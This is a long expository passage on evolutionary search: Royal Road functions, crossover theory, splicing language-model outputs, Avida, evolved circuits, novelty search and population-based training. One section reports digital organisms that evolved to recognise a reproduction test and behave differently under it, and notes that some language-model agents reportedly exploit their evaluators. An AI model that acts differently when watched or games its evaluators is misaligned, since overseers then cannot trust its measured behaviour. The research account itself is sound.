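Other conditions fail because they conflict. To keep sampling each block independently, the population must hold both 0s and 1s at every position, which requires slow selection and plenty of mutation. To preserve found blocks, it needs strong selection and little mutation. A perfect 64-digit string survives copying 73% of the time if each digit mutates with probability 0.005, but less than 4% of the time if that probability is 0.05. Crossover must also join two blocks faster than the search discovers new ones, and the problem must have enough blocks for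 a factor of N to matter.

### Easier roads and harder ones

Mitchell and her co-authors redesigned the problem with these conditions in mind. In R3, they put 24 digits that do not affect the score between neighbouring blocks, so that crossover could separate the blocks more easily. They also cut the rewards. A string with no complete block scores 1.0, and each new level of progress adds only 0.2, so copies of the first string to complete a block no longer take over the population. With 2,000 strings, hitchhiking fell sharply and the population held examples of every block throughout each run.

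R4 removes the spacers and doubles the problem to 16 blocks in 128 digits. A string's score rises when it completes a block, and rises again when it completes a neighbouring pair, a group of four and a group of eight. In 37 preliminary runs, the genetic algorithm and the hill climber took about the same time to complete one block. The genetic algorithm completed pairs and groups of four much sooner, and about twice as many of its runs completed a group of four. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

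Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, points out that R4 reversed the result by making the problem easier for the genetic algorithm. He tried making it harder for the hill climber instead. His function has eight blocks worth 1 point each, with bonuses for pairs, groups of four and the whole string. It also has "potholes", which subtract 0.1 points when one block is complete and the block next to it has a 1 in certain positions. After a climber finishes one block, its score must usually drop slightly before it can finish the neighbouring block.

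The genetic algorithm found the best string in 48 of 50 runs, taking about 65,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded. None of the four hill climbers found it, and the random-mutation climber completed a pair in only two runs. Belding then changed one rule, letting the climber accept any drop in fitness of up to 0.1. This version succeeded in all 50 runs and needed about 6,200 evaluations.

A fair objection is that Belding gave his climber the depth of the potholes. He replies that the original climber has a built-in assumption too, that the depth is zero. He also notes that the genetic algorithm still beats this type of climber on R4. His experiment therefore does not refute the building block hypothesis, but it shows that a hill climber may need little information to match the genetic algorithm.

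Recombination did better on a problem from *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004), a slope broken up by hurdles. A genetic algorithm without crossover beat two kinds of hill climber, and adding crossover improved it substantially. Unlike the Royal Road experiments, this comparison separates the benefit of a population from the benefit of recombination.

Juels and Wattenberg (1995), in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, tried simple hill climbing on two problems from the literature that nobody had designed to test recombination. One was scheduling jobs on machines, and the other was finding a program that uses three digits as an address to select one of eight others. Hill climbing matched or beat the genetic algorithms that other researchers had built for these problems.

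Even when adding crossover helps, it may not be combining good parts, because crossover changes many digits at once and large random changes can help a search on their own. In 1995, Terry Jones proposed testing for this by crossing each parent with a freshly generated random string instead of with another parent. If the search does just as well, ordinary crossover gained nothing from what selection had found in the second parent.

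### Recombination without building blocks

Burjorjee (2013) offers a different account of what recombination does well in *The Fundamental Learning Problem that Genetic Algorithms with Uniform Crossover Solve Efficiently*. Uniform crossover takes each digit from either parent at random, so it breaks up short blocks as readily as long ones. It often works, even though the building block hypothesis implies that it should be a poor method.

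He measures whether a set of positions matters by its *effect*. He computes the average score for each way of filling those positions, and the effect is the variance of these averages. Suppose a string scores 1 if its first two digits match and 0 otherwise. Strings starting with 0 and strings starting with 1 both average 0.5, so the first position alone has no effect. The four ways of filling the first two positions average 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the pair has an effect of 0.25.

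Burjorjee hypothesizes that the algorithm detects small sets of positions with a sizeable effect, fixes them at a good combination of values, and keeps searching the remaining positions. The positions need not be neighbours. A string of 1,000 digits has only 994 runs of seven neighbouring positions, but about 2 × 10^17 sets of seven positions.

In his test problem, seven hidden positions in a longer string determine the score. The score is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that it is wrong one time in five. Knowing six of the seven digits gives no information about the score, so there are no smaller building blocks to find.

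He ran a genetic algorithm with 1,500 strings for 800 generations, and repeated this 3,000 times. In his account, the relevant positions settle on one digit across the population and the others do not, showing which positions matter. Irrelevant positions don't influence the relevant ones, so he argues that the number of evaluations in a run does not have to grow with the length of the string.

To identify every position correctly, he repeats the whole run and takes majority votes. If one run misjudges a position with probability 1/8, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 0.043. Two more rounds of voting, for 27 runs in all, bring the error below 1 in 10,000. Each round roughly squares the error while tripling the number of runs. For a string of length n, the number of evaluations therefore grows as (log n)^1.585, where 1.585 is the base-2 logarithm of 3.

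This growth is slow, but the constant is large, and one run uses about 1.2 million evaluations. A method written for this problem could flip many digits at once, check whether the score changes, and narrow down to a relevant position by repeated halving. For 1,000 digits, with 50 repeats per check to average out the errors, it would find all seven positions in under 10,000 evaluations. The genetic algorithm's advantage is that nobody had to specify the kind of rule in advance.

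The argument also covers only seven positions with that error rate, and it rests partly on statistical tests, though at the extreme significance level of 10^−100. The idea that the same process explains success on practical problems is still a hypothesis.

### Proofs that recombination can be essential

In *Real Royal Road Functions*, first presented in 2001, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved that a genetic algorithm with crossover solves certain problems in polynomial time, while methods that use only mutation and selection need exponential time.

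One of their functions scores strings in which at most two thirds of the digits are 1s by the number of 1s, and breaks ties by the length of the longest unbroken run of 1s. Strings with more 1s score 0, except the string of all 1s, which has the highest score. The search can therefore reach strings that are two thirds 1s by following rising scores, but there are no rising scores to follow across the wide gap between those strings and the string of all 1s.

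With 12 digits, the best strings on the near side of the gap have eight 1s in a row. Two of them are 111111110000 and 000011111111. If crossover cuts both at the same point, anywhere from after the fourth digit to after the eighth, joining the first part of the first string to the last part of the second gives twelve 1s. Five of the 11 possible cuts work. A mutation that flips each digit with probability 1/12 would have to flip exactly the four 0s in one of these strings, which happens about once in 42,000 attempts.

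The difference grows quickly with the length of the string. With 120 digits, about a third of the cuts still work, but the chance of the right mutation is below 1 in 10^83. Each parent has the parts the other lacks, but both are so far from the best string that mutation is unlikely to reach it.

The proof requires a population large enough to hold runs of 1s in every possible place, and a replacement rule that discards duplicates first. Without variety, the two complementary parents might never be present together. The type of crossover also matters, because uniform crossover would make the right child from the 12-digit parents only once in 256 attempts, and from the 120-digit parents once in 2^80. Jansen and Wegener designed a separate function for uniform crossover.

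Their earlier proof, from 1999, concerns a narrower gap, whose width grows only as the logarithm of the string's length. Mutation alone takes more than polynomial time to cross this gap, and adding uniform crossover makes the time polynomial. But the proof requires crossover to be far rarer than practitioners normally make it.

On simpler problems, the gain is much smaller. Dirk Sudholt studied the task of maximising the number of 1s in a string of n binary digits, where each digit is its own building block. The best algorithm that mutates each digit independently needs about 2.72 × n ln n evaluations. He proved that adding crossover makes the search at least twice as fast, ignoring smaller terms. With the mutation rate adjusted to suit crossover, the search needs only about 1.19 × n ln n evaluations.

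The gain comes from crossover keeping a mutation's useful changes while undoing its harmful ones. Suppose a mutation turns 111100 into 011110, fixing one digit and spoiling another, so the score stays at 4. If the search keeps both strings and crosses them, four of the five possible cuts produce 111110, which scores 5.

Sudholt's result requires a population of moderate size and a rule that prefers distinct strings to duplicates when scores are tied. Even then, the hill climber that flips exactly one digit at a time is slightly faster, needing only about n ln n evaluations. Recombination speeds up a search on a smooth slope that would have succeeded anyway, while on problems like Jansen and Wegener's it finds solutions that mutation alone would practically never reach.

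### Parts that work in many combinations

All these results concern how quickly recombination finds the best whole string. In 2008, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou, Jonathan Dushoff and Marcus Feldman studied what kind of part it favours. Using a standard model from population genetics, they found that sexual reproduction favours gene variants that perform well in many combinations, a property they called *mixability*, even over variants that belong to the best single combination.

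In an invented example, each variant combines one of two versions of part A with one of ten versions of part B. A1 scores 10 with B1 and 0 with the other nine versions of B, while A2 scores 6 with all ten. All 20 combinations start out equally common, and each gets copies in proportion to its score. Without recombination, A1 with B1 eventually takes over because it has the highest score.

If recombination shuffles the parts completely in every generation, A1 is usually paired with a B that does not suit it, so it scores 1 on average, while A2 scores 6. A1's share drops from 50% to 14% in one generation, to 6% in the next, and then towards zero. The population ends with an average score of 6 and has lost the combination that scored 10.

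The later generations have lost their best variant, which is a failure if the goal is the highest score. But the surviving part has passed a harder test by working alongside everything the population contained, so it is more likely to work with a new B. The theory suggests how a recombining search might collect reusable parts, though Livnat and his co-authors studied organisms, and their results do not guarantee that such parts will combine into a new capability.

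### What selection on scores can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning and asked which behaviours it could reach in a feasible time. In his theory of *evolvability*, published in the late 2000s, each organism has a rule that gives a response to every situation. The organism's score is how well its rule agrees, over situations drawn at random, with an ideal rule that always gives the best response.

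In each generation, the process can test only a limited number of mutated rules on a limited number of situations, and it can use only their scores. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal rule in the class within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Valiant showed that some simple classes of rules are evolvable when all situations are equally likely, such as rules that respond when every feature on some fixed list is present.

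Other rules do not qualify. Suppose the ideal rule responds when an odd number of the features in some unknown set are present. With 50 features, there are 2^50 possible sets. A rule based on any wrong set agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by a single feature. All the wrong sets therefore get the same score, so selection cannot favor those closer to the right one.

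Valiant's result seems to contradict Burjorjee's, in which a genetic algorithm solves a parity (odd-or-even) problem. But Burjorjee fixes the number of relevant positions at seven, so the number of possible sets grows only as the seventh power of the string length, whereas Valiant's result allows the set to be any size. Burjorjee's strings are also the inputs to the hidden rule, so his algorithm can choose which inputs to test. Valiant's organisms have to evolve the rule itself from situations they do not choose.

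Varun Kanade later added recombination to Valiant's model and showed that it can greatly reduce the number of generations needed, in some cases exponentially, but requires a larger population. Recombination doesn't help with the 50-feature example, because combining two rules with uninformative scores produces another rule whose score is just as uninformative. A fitness function that rewarded partial progress would change the problem, but to write one, someone would have to know what counts as partial progress.

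### Splicing a language model's outputs

The same requirement applies to a recent use of these ideas on text. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* argues that joining parts of a model's answers can produce text that ordinary sampling doesn't reach.

The region is defined by *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. A long answer results from many random choices, whose surprisals tend to average out. Under suitable assumptions, nearly all sampled answers therefore fall within a narrow band around the average surprisal. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time will give close to 900 heads in almost every run of 1,000 flips, even though the single most likely sequence is 1,000 heads.

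Splicing breaks the connection between one part of an answer and the next. Suppose a model writes two words. The first is A or B with equal probability, and the second repeats the first 90% of the time. The words differ in 10% of ordinary samples, but in half of pairs spliced from separate answers. Splicing therefore raises the pair's average surprisal under the model from 1.02 to 1.90 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

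The general argument makes two assumptions. Each token must give at least ρ nats of information about the next one, on average, and the model's uncertainty about the next token must never exceed κ nats once it has seen everything before it. Joining segments from different answers at m fixed places then raises the expected surprisal by at least mρ. If the band extends ε nats per token on either side of the average, with ε greater than κ, spliced answers of length T have some guaranteed chance of leaving it when

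mρ > εT + ln 2

This condition is demanding. With T = 1,000, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.3, it requires 301 joins, or about one every three tokens. A single crossover still increases the expected surprisal, but the argument does not guarantee that the result will leave the band. An early version of the paper presented the claim as a theorem under different assumptions. The current version presents it as a motivation and describes the analysis as "not a formal theory."

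An experiment with a small Llama model gives more direct evidence. The band here is the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of surprisal per token among ordinary continuations of answers to mathematics problems. When the model continued an answer, 10.2% of the results were above the band, about the 10% that the definition implies. With direct splicing, 33.0% were above it, and when the model was asked to rewrite an answer using a segment from another, 27.3% were. Splicing makes unusual answers more common, though ordinary sampling also produces them.

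Unusual answers are often bad, so the method needs a separate way to pick out useful combinations. It asks the model to break the problem into smaller goals, each with its own check, and scores partial answers by how many goals they meet. It also uses these scores to pair answers that meet different goals.

The early version of the paper includes a calculation much like the one for the idealised genetic algorithm. Suppose a correct answer must meet five independent goals, and each sampled answer meets any given goal with probability 0.1. On average, an answer that meets all five appears once in 100,000 samples, but about 23 samples are enough to see each goal met at least once. The goals replace the list of blocks, but a language model writes the list of goals and may get it wrong. The successful parts must also still work after the method joins them.

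In one example, the question was which record label signed the artist who recorded the album *Back to Bedlam*. The first attempt's answer was Atlantic Records. The second identified both Atlantic and Custard Records as involved, but its conclusion was also wrong. Moving a reasoning step from the second attempt into the first produced the right answer, Custard Records. Two wrong attempts do not show that further sampling would have failed.

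The method has two halves, splicing and the smaller goals, and a test on logic puzzles removed each in turn. Performance fell without splicing, and without the smaller goals it was close to that of ordinary training or worse, even though splicing still produced unusual answers. On these puzzles, variety had little value without a way to identify which answers were useful.

The argument is about outputs, and the model that writes them doesn't change during the search, so finding a correct spliced answer does not yet produce a variant with a new capability. The method can create such a variant by training the model on the answers the search finds. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, this training raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 4.0% to 9.1%, while the same training on ordinary samples lowered it to 2.1%. The spliced answers were evidently better training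 material, but we cannot tell from average accuracy whether the trained model solves questions that the original would have failed over many attempts.

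## Functions that arose in simulated organisms, hardware and game-playing agents

The designers of a problem like R1 know the best string before the search begins, so they learn only how fast the search finds it. From the 1990s on, other researchers evolved computer programs, electronic circuits and game players whose final form they could not have written down in advance. Most well-known stories about evolved abilities come from this work. Few of the experiments included the comparisons needed to show what the search contributed, but an experiment with self-copying programs included an important comparison of this kind.

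### Programs that evolved to compare numbers

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each program is a loop of instructions chosen from a set of 26. Every population started as 3,600 identical copies of a handwritten program with 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A copy of the starting program picked up 0.225 mutations on average. Each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour, so the population stayed the same size.

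A program needed energy to run its instructions, and it could earn more by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. Programs with more energy ran faster and left more copies. The only logic instruction available was `nand`, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1, so the reward for each function depended on the number of `nand` operations it requires.

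| Function | The output digit is 1 when | Fewest `nand` operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | The input digit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | The two inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | Both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | One chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | At least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | One chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | Both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
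| XOR | The inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | The inputs are equal | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs NOT and AND gets 2 × 4 = 8 times the energy. EQU, the hardest function, compares two numbers digit by digit. Given 1100 and 1010, it returns 1001, because only the first and last digits match. A program earns the reward only if all 32 digits of its answer are right, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

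No single mutation could give the starting program even the easiest function. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the starting program's speed, and by the end 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

EQU was a new capability, since the starting program could not perform any logic function. But the researchers had targeted it by giving it the largest reward on the list, and they had written their own EQU program, which took 19 instructions. They did not design the way each population performed the function. The first successful programs used between 17 and 43 instructions for it, although 17 is an underestimate because that program contained some redundant code.

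### When the simpler functions earned nothing

In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. By the 3/K rule of thumb, zero successes in 50 populations implies a success rate below about 6%, compared with 46% when all nine functions earned energy.

This control helps distinguish between two possible explanations for the 23 successes. A population might find EQU simply by producing enough mutants, or it might need selection to preserve useful steps along the way. The EQU-only populations tested more variants, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. They also had the same mutations and the same final reward, so the best explanation for their failure is the lack of rewards for simpler functions.

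No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. At least one of the ten evolved EQU under every combination, as did 124 of the 360 populations overall.

They also replaced each instruction of one population's first EQU program with a blank to see how the new function used the old ones. EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations, the last mutation before EQU appeared removed at least one function that the program's parent had.

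A critic could say that the researchers biased the experiment in their favour by choosing a hard function that can be built from easier, rewarded ones. The researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires this. Their reply successfully defends Darwin's theory, but because people chose the whole series of rewards, the experiment can tell us less about undesigned abilities.

A test for an untargeted ability would have rewarded the eight simpler functions but not EQU. The researchers did not report such a run. In 20 of the 23 populations, however, the mutation that produced EQU would have lowered fitness if EQU had earned nothing. This suggests that EQU might still have appeared without a reward, but selection would usually have removed it.

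The experiment provides little evidence about recombination, because the programs reproduced asexually. All the parts of EQU accumulated in a single line of descent, one mutation after another. The researchers also did not compare the population with a search that follows a single program.

The population may have helped, though. In three of the 23 cases, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. One of these mutations destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. The next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. A hill climber that rejects every loss of fitness, like those in the Royal Road experiments, would have discarded this program.

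### A circuit that told two tones apart

Selection on intermediate steps was just as important in hardware. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The search used a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic and wiring that software can change. A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

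Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses one cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one tone repeats every thousandth of a second and the other every ten-thousandth. The circuit had to distinguish these much longer intervals using only its fast-reacting parts, which many people thought was impossible.

The genetic algorithm kept 50 strings, used one-point crossover with probability 0.7, and made an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a string, it configured the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed. The graded score rewarded small improvements that the threshold would have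 hidden.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant voltage whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 650, the output had begun to differ between the tones, and by generation 4,100 it was switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit was using. He held cells at constant values, one after another, and left them that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

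The chip's makers meant each cell to act as a logic gate, which is either on or off. But a gate is made of transistors, which can take intermediate voltages when no clock gives them time to settle. The evolved circuit relied on this analogue behaviour, which engineers normally suppress to keep their designs manageable. Later tests showed that the circuit is inactive during each high pulse of its input, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, its output reflects the pulse's length. Some physical property of the chip evidently stores this information, possibly stray capacitance, though the investigators could not confirm that.

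Thompson's fitness function rewarded tone discrimination, so the ability was targeted, but nobody designed the mechanism. None of the 50 random starting circuits could do the task at all, but 50 circuits is a very small random-search baseline for a run of about 250,000 evaluations. Thompson did not report a longer random search or a run without crossover.

The strings in the population had already become similar to one another before fitness began to rise. Crossing two nearly identical strings changes very little, so crossover is less likely to have played a large role, and the building block hypothesis does not fit this run well.

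### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Paul Layzell had to give partial credit to evolve a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation failed, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore rewarded a strong output signal even if it was only noise, as Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Circuits whose output exceeded 60 Hz also scored more for being close to the target frequency and for staying steady.

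With this help, 10 of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but they did so by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals happened to be steady enough during the two-thousandths of a second when the program took its measurements, but an oscilloscope showed that the circuits were not oscillating stably.

A radio receiver needs an aerial, and the experimenters had not supplied one. The circuits used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, connected to an open switch. The switch's very high resistance kept the weak signals from draining away. The circuits' output voltage also rose when someone held a hand nearby.

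Radio reception is one of the better candidates for an ability that nobody designed. The experimenters had not planned for the circuits to sense anything, but the fitness function rewarded a strong signal at the right frequency, which an amplified radio wave could provide. The search therefore selected for radio reception indirectly, although nobody had anticipated it. The circuits also lacked the ability that Layzell wanted.

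Bird and Layzell claim that a simulation could not have produced a new sensor like this. Whoever writes a simulation must specify how the environment affects each part, so the possible inputs are fixed from the start. In the laboratory, anything that influences a transistor can become an input. Some of their oscillators depended on a soldering iron plugged in on a nearby bench, and some earlier circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected.

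Their argument is strong for sensors, but builders do not always understand what they have specified. Many researchers have found errors in their simulations that acted as unplanned resources for the search.

### Loopholes, bugs and better solutions

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such experiences from over 50 researchers and sorted them into four groups. The first group involves misspecified fitness functions, where the search earns a high score without doing what the researcher wanted. The second involves bugs in software or hardware. The third consists of legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, and the fourth of results that resemble things biologists have found in nature.

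In a case of misspecification, Charles Ofria tried to stop programs in Avida from evolving faster reproduction so that he could study something else. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

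Ofria then randomised the inputs, but the programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent. Nobody had asked for programs that behave differently under test, but the test made this behaviour necessary for survival. Researchers now report that some language-model agents also exploit their evaluators.

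In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop a plane on an aircraft carrier without straining the plane or its pilot, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They exploited a bug in the simulator by applying a force so large that it produced a number the simulator couldn't store. The number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms that earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense the end of the trail, so the researchers thought even the best one would have to take one step too many. But one run produced an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. The scoring did not reward counting itself, but only an organism that counted could earn the last point. This organism stopped after a fixed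 number of steps, so its counter would not work on a trail of another length.

Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990, is closer to an untargeted case because its self-copying programs had no explicit fitness function. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system, but complex behaviour appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter, so copying them took less processor time. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that took processor time from them.

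Ray designed a flexible way for programs to find pieces of code, and the parasites used it to find code in their neighbours. He did not score programs on parasitism or resistance. The builder of such a system controls the outcome only through the rules of the environment.

### What the anecdotes leave out

These stories show that evolutionary searches can produce results their builders did not expect, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90, and published a selection they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose searches did only what they expected had no reason to write in, and the collection does not count the runs behind each story. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey to measure how common surprise is. The figures of 23 populations out of 50 in Avida and 10 oscillators out of 20 are more informative because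 they include the failures.

The stories also rarely compare the search with simpler methods, and a surprising result may have been easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They knew of an elegant design that steers by making small corrections, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning in loops. The spinning robots also coped better than the elegant design with high speeds and differences in hardware.

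Watson and Ficici found the reason when they examined the possible settings. A very large share of them produce spinning, while the elegant design needs a delicate balance, so a random search would probably have found spinning robots too. They were surprised because they knew about the elegant design and hadn't realised how common spinning was.

Retellings can also exaggerate details. In the collection, Thompson's circuit works only at the temperature of his laboratory and depends on the peculiarities of his chip. Thompson reported that it worked across the 10 °C range it had experienced during the run. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and a different circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit did depend on the physical details of its surroundings,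 but less strictly than the collection suggests.

### Novelty search

When partial credit misleads a search, one response is to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. Kenneth Stanley had this idea while using Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. He was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few generations later, he had a picture of a car. He had not been aiming for a car, and selecting for resemblance to one would probably have rejected the alien face at the start.

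Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this experience into *novelty search*. The builders choose a way to describe what a variant does, such as the place where a robot finishes. The search then scores each variant by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already seen:

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones

With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 metre from one earlier finishing point and 3 metres from the next nearest scores 2, the average of the two distances. If many robots then stop at the same place, its novelty falls, and selection favours robots that finish elsewhere. The archive keeps the search from returning to places it has left.

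Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The conventional fitness function rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, which led the population into the dead ends. Escaping meant first moving away from the goal, which lowered the score. In their 2011 journal paper, search using this fitness function solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

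A control that chose parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal therefore did no better than random selection, while selecting for novelty did far better. All three searches mutated and recombined the robots' neural networks in the same way, so the difference came from the selection rule.

The result depends on the maze. A fitness function that measured distance along the corridors would have avoided the dead ends, although writing one requires knowing the route. Novelty search also works best when the range of possible behaviors is limited. In this maze, a population that keeps finishing in new places must eventually finish near the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander into empty space, both methods usually failed.

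Novelty search also depends on its designers' choices. They described a robot's behaviour by its finishing position, so the search looked for a kind of variety that was relevant to solving mazes. If they had used the number of turns the robot made instead, nothing in particular would have directed the search towards the exit.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* brings back the score but uses it only to compare variants that behave alike. MAP-Elites, one of the main methods, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best variant it has found for each cell. A slow robot with an unusual gait can therefore survive alongside a fast one with an ordinary gait, and its descendants may later become fast.

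Antoine Cully and his colleagues used MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot. They described each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and scored it by speed. If each share has five possible levels, the grid has 5^6 = 15,625 cells. When the real robot broke a leg, it could try promising gaits from the grid and, in under two minutes, find one that still worked.

One cell in the builders' grid called for a robot that walked with its six feet never touching the ground. The builders assumed the cell would stay empty, but Lehman and colleagues report that the search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The builders had defined the cell but did not anticipate this way of filling it. Quality-diversity search is good at producing such answers because it runs a separate competition for every combination of features, including those the builders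 think impossible.

Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to many places on a table. When they disabled the gripper, they expected the arm only to push the box around. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, which let the arm hold the box and carry it.

### Agents that played Capture the Flag

DeepMind trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues describe the agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and *Science* published the work in 2019. Two teams compete to take each other's flags on randomly generated maps, and each agent sees only the pixels on its own screen and its game points.

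Winning a five-minute game is too rare a signal to teach an agent which of its thousands of actions were useful. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, but nobody knew how much each event should count. The researchers left this choice to *population-based training*, which combines two processes:

- Each agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, which adjusted its neural network by gradient descent to increase its own internal reward. That reward was a weighted sum of game events.
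- The population, 30 agents in all, evolved the weights on those events, along with training settings such as the learning rate. Agents that won too few games gave way to mutated copies of better ones.

For example, one agent might value capturing a flag ten times as much as tagging an opponent, while another valued them equally. Each would learn to play by its own values, and evolution would then keep the values of the agents that won more games. The agents thus learned their skills through gradient descent, in pursuit of goals that evolution had shaped.

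The trained agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for 12 hours but won only 25% of their games. Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions, as they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for the humans. When the researchers lowered the agents' tagging accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often but stayed ahead of the humans.

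A program that groups short stretches of play by similarity found that the agents used several of the same tactics as human players. Agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, and defended their own base. The game awards points for events, not for waiting or following, so no one had rewarded these tactics directly. But they helped agents win games, and selection in the population favored winning. The tactics are weak examples of surprising behavior because they were familiar to anyone who plays the game.

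It is even less clear that the population produced these tactics. Jaderberg and colleagues saw agents wait in the opponents' base only when one part of the agents' network updated more slowly than the other. Agents trained the same way without this design did not use the tactic, so population-based training was not enough to produce it. Following a teammate appeared partway through training and then faded, which fits trial-and-error learning as well as it fits selection.

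In the paper's comparisons, the complete system worked better than simpler alternatives. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, like the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. Agents that played against themselves with hand-tuned rewards improved but did not reach the level of strong humans. The full agents differed from these in several ways at once, because they had evolved rewards, evolved settings, a new network design and a varied set of opponents.

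The varied opponents alone might explain much of the gain. An agent that meets 30 different players cannot rely on a trick that works against only one of them, even if no agent is ever replaced. Separating this effect from that of selection would require training the same 30 agents together without selection.

*Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later tested a smaller part of the process by training new agents on the same game and varying the weight of an additional training objective. Agents learned better when population-based training adjusted this weight than with any of the fixed values tested. This is evidence that population-based training tunes learning well, which is a more modest achievement than discovering a tactic.

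Agents can also develop unexpected tactics without selection on a population. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned by gradient descent while playing against copies of themselves. Hiders barricaded themselves behind boxes, seekers brought ramps to climb over the walls, and some seekers learned to ride on top of a moving box, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. Improving opponents pushed the agents to find new tactics. The experiment did not choose among variants by their scores, so it is not evidence about population-based search, although results like these are sometimes described as evolution.

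## Search over network architectures and learning rules

In the Capture the Flag experiment, evolution tuned rewards and training settings, while gradient descent trained networks that people had designed. *Neural architecture search* also automates the design, setting how many layers a network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. An architecture needs trained weights to perform a task, so scoring one variant usually means training a whole network.

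### Evolving image classifiers from poor beginnings

Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, evolved networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They described each network by a graph and a learning rate. The graph's points held intermediate results, and each link was either a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, or a connection that passed data on unchanged.

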